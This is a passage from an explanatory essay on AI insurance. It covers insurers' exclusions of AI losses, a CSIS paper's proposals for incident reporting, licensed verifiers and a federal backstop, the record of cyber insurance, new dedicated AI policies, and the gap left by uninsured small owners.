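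An insurer that excludes AI losses also no longer has a reason to make AI safer. If it won't pay for the flooded kitchen, it doesn't need to ask how the shop tests its agent. The shop has more reason to be careful, since it will bear the loss itself, but only if it knows about the exclusion. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), says most companies that have lost AI cover don't know it. Her company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

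### What CSIS proposes

Allen argues that insurers are withdrawing mainly because they often don't know which models a business uses, what it uses them for, or whether the safeguards it describes exist. The CSIS paper cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The trade body that ran the survey found that most answers were based on opinion instead of data, and that underwriters collected little information on AI use.

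An open-weight model solves part of this problem because an insurer can download it and run its own tests. It can't do that with a hosted model that the developer restricts to selected customers. But a customer may have retrained its copy of the open-weight model, and no host has records of how the customer uses it, so the insurer would have to inspect the system on the customer's premises.

Allen fears that the withdrawal of cover will slow the adoption of AI, because many businesses can't win contracts without insurance. But his evidence that cover is disappearing consists largely of filings, and one of his statistics exaggerates the gap. In a table that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of policy, 90 of the 112 combinations count as excluded. A business needs only one policy to cover a given loss, and some of the exclusions are to be expected, since an employment policy, for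 example, isn't meant to cover property damage.

Allen's first proposal is a national database of AI incidents at NIST. Companies would voluntarily report mistakes and near misses in return for some protection from enforcement, and the database would remove their names. American pilots and air traffic controllers already file tens of thousands of reports a year on these terms. A law would make reporting compulsory for severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. This proposal is probably the most useful of his ideas, though insurers would also need to know how many AI systems ran without trouble, because fifty bad refunds among 100 agents is a much higher failure rate than fifty among a million.

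Allen also wants the association of state insurance regulators to set up a working group with federal agencies before ISO writes a second set of exclusions, this time for AI agents. The group would recommend how broad exclusions should be and identify which risks businesses can no longer insure. It would also set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's introduced a similar rule for cyber risks in 2019. Clear declarations might lead to more exclusions, but customers would learn about them before they had a loss.

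Allen would have governments license the independent verifiers discussed earlier, to give insurers more information. Fathom, the nonprofit behind the model law on such verifiers, paid for his paper. He answers Weil's comparison with credit-rating agencies by noting that verifiers would need a public licence, and that bills in some states would bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. The ban would remove one conflict of interest, but those companies would still choose and pay their verifiers.

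His remaining proposal is meant for a year with $10 billion in losses. Congress would prepare a federal backstop, a promise to pay the part of a catastrophic loss that private insurers can't.

### What cyber insurance achieved

People who hope AI losses can be insured rely heavily on the example of cyber insurance, which began in the late 1990s with narrow policies and low limits. Over the next two decades, the Insurance Services Office (ISO) removed cyber losses from ordinary liability policies, and specialist insurers sold separate cover. A series of large data breaches between 2013 and 2017 gave these insurers enough claims to set prices with more confidence. American businesses came to spend several billion dollars a year on cyber policies.

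The cyber insurance market grew, but it may not have made its customers much safer. In 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied its record for lessons about AI and concluded that cyber insurance had largely failed as a regulator. According to CSIS's summary of their findings, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. Insurers set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They may even have helped to finance the criminals by routinely reimbursing customers who had paid ransoms. Wolff reached the same conclusion in a book on the market's history.

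Allen's paper draws on cyber insurance in two ways that are hard to reconcile. It first says that underwriters' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice, but later accepts the critics' account and treats cyber insurance as a warning. Both could be true if companies adopted the measures on insurers' checklists but those measures did little to prevent losses. Researchers could test this by comparing break-ins at insured companies with those at similar uninsured ones, or by following companies before and after an insurer imposed a requirement. Either method needs incident data, which insurers never pooled systematically. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore want regulators to make companies report AI incidents in a standard form, rather than wait for insurers to collect the data.

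Insurers can't simply reuse their cyber checklists for AI either. Kenneally told Hinton that standard cyber controls had not helped in 92% of AI incidents. She is again promoting her own business, but her general point is plausible. Strong passwords and backups won't stop an agent with permission to issue refunds from issuing too many.

The record on correlated losses is more encouraging, since insurers still sell cyber cover after the NotPetya attack of 2017 and a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike in 2024 each hit many companies at once. But payment was not always quick. The drug maker Merck's insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied to its roughly $1.4 billion in NotPetya losses, and the two sides did not settle until January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

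### Dedicated cover and public backstops

Some insurers argue that exclusions make dedicated AI cover possible. Lam told Insurance Journal that without them an underwriter might refuse to insure a customer at all. An insurer that excludes AI can still cover a shop for wet floors and delivery accidents, and a specialist can charge separately to cover the shop's AI agent. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They noted that existing policies were already paying some AI claims, and expected a separate market to grow as it had for cyber risks.

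Some insurers have begun to sell cover for AI losses. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026. It pays for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, the three kinds of harm that ISO's broadest exclusion removes. In June the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products. The start-up Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Testudo, another start-up, launched a policy in January. Its chief executive told S&P Global that many insurers are unaware of their exposure to generative AI.

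These policies don't yet fill every gap. Rosanes reported in August that Trades Coverage had found no standalone product in the state-regulated market that restored the cover contractors lost to the exclusions. The limits are also far too low for the largest companies. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, while the lawsuits against it run to billions. None of the new policies removes the problem of a shared flaw, and a specialist that insures only AI agents is more exposed to it than a general insurer, which also collects premiums for fire and car insurance.

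Governments have backed insurance for losses of that size before. Private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power on terms the utilities could afford, so the American government agreed to back the utilities under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Britain helped set up a reinsurance pool in 1993 after IRA bombs in London led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism. The United States created a government backstop for terrorism insurance in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

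Allen prefers the nuclear model because the industry pays before taxpayers do. Each nuclear operator carries its own insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a second layer, and the government is the backstop for losses beyond both layers. AIUC and its co-authors have sketched an AI version with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Under that plan, private insurance would pay the first $500 million of the $10 billion loss in the table, and the pool would pay the other $9.5 billion. The government would pay nothing unless the loss exceeded both layers.

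Reactors are much easier to insure in this way than AI models. The United States has roughly 100 commercial reactors, all under one regulator, and an accident would happen at a single known site. A faulty model could cause losses in thousands of businesses that have no regulator in common. Congress would have to define in advance what counts as a single AI catastrophe and who decides that one has happened, or the parties could spend years in court, as Merck did. It would also be hard to collect the industry's share. If the flaw was in a Chinese open-weight model, American developers might have to pay for a competitor's mistake while that competitor contributed nothing.

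A backstop can also make insurers careless. AIUC and its co-authors warn that the terrorism programme works as a subsidy, and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. An insurer that expects the government to pay in the worst year has less reason to limit how many of its customers use the same model. Charging insurers for the protection would help, but someone would first have to estimate the risk that the insurers couldn't price.

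### Who stays uninsured

Liability insurance protects what a person owns, so people who own little have little reason to buy it. Suppose a hobbyist with $10,000 in savings runs an agent that has a 1% yearly chance of doing $1 million of damage to strangers. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, so an insurer would have to charge at least that. But the hobbyist can't lose more than their savings, so their own expected loss is only $100 a year. Buying the policy makes no financial sense for them, and without it the strangers would go mostly uncompensated. A small company that can go bankrupt is in a similar position.

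When an attacker causes the harm, the victims and their insurers bear the cost. Insurers have usually assumed that a sophisticated attack is expensive to carry out. William Altman of CyberCube, which models cyber risk, told CSIS's readers that this may no longer hold. In the past, he said, criminals had to pay a whole team to carry out a ransomware attack, so many businesses weren't worth the expense.

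If a downloaded model can do the team's work, small businesses that were not worth a criminal's time become targets too, and they are the least likely to have cyber cover. Many criminals could also use the same model to attack the same unpatched software in the same week. The CSIS paper cites an estimate that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. Cyber insurers can therefore face correlated claims from AI-enabled attacks even if none of their customers uses AI.
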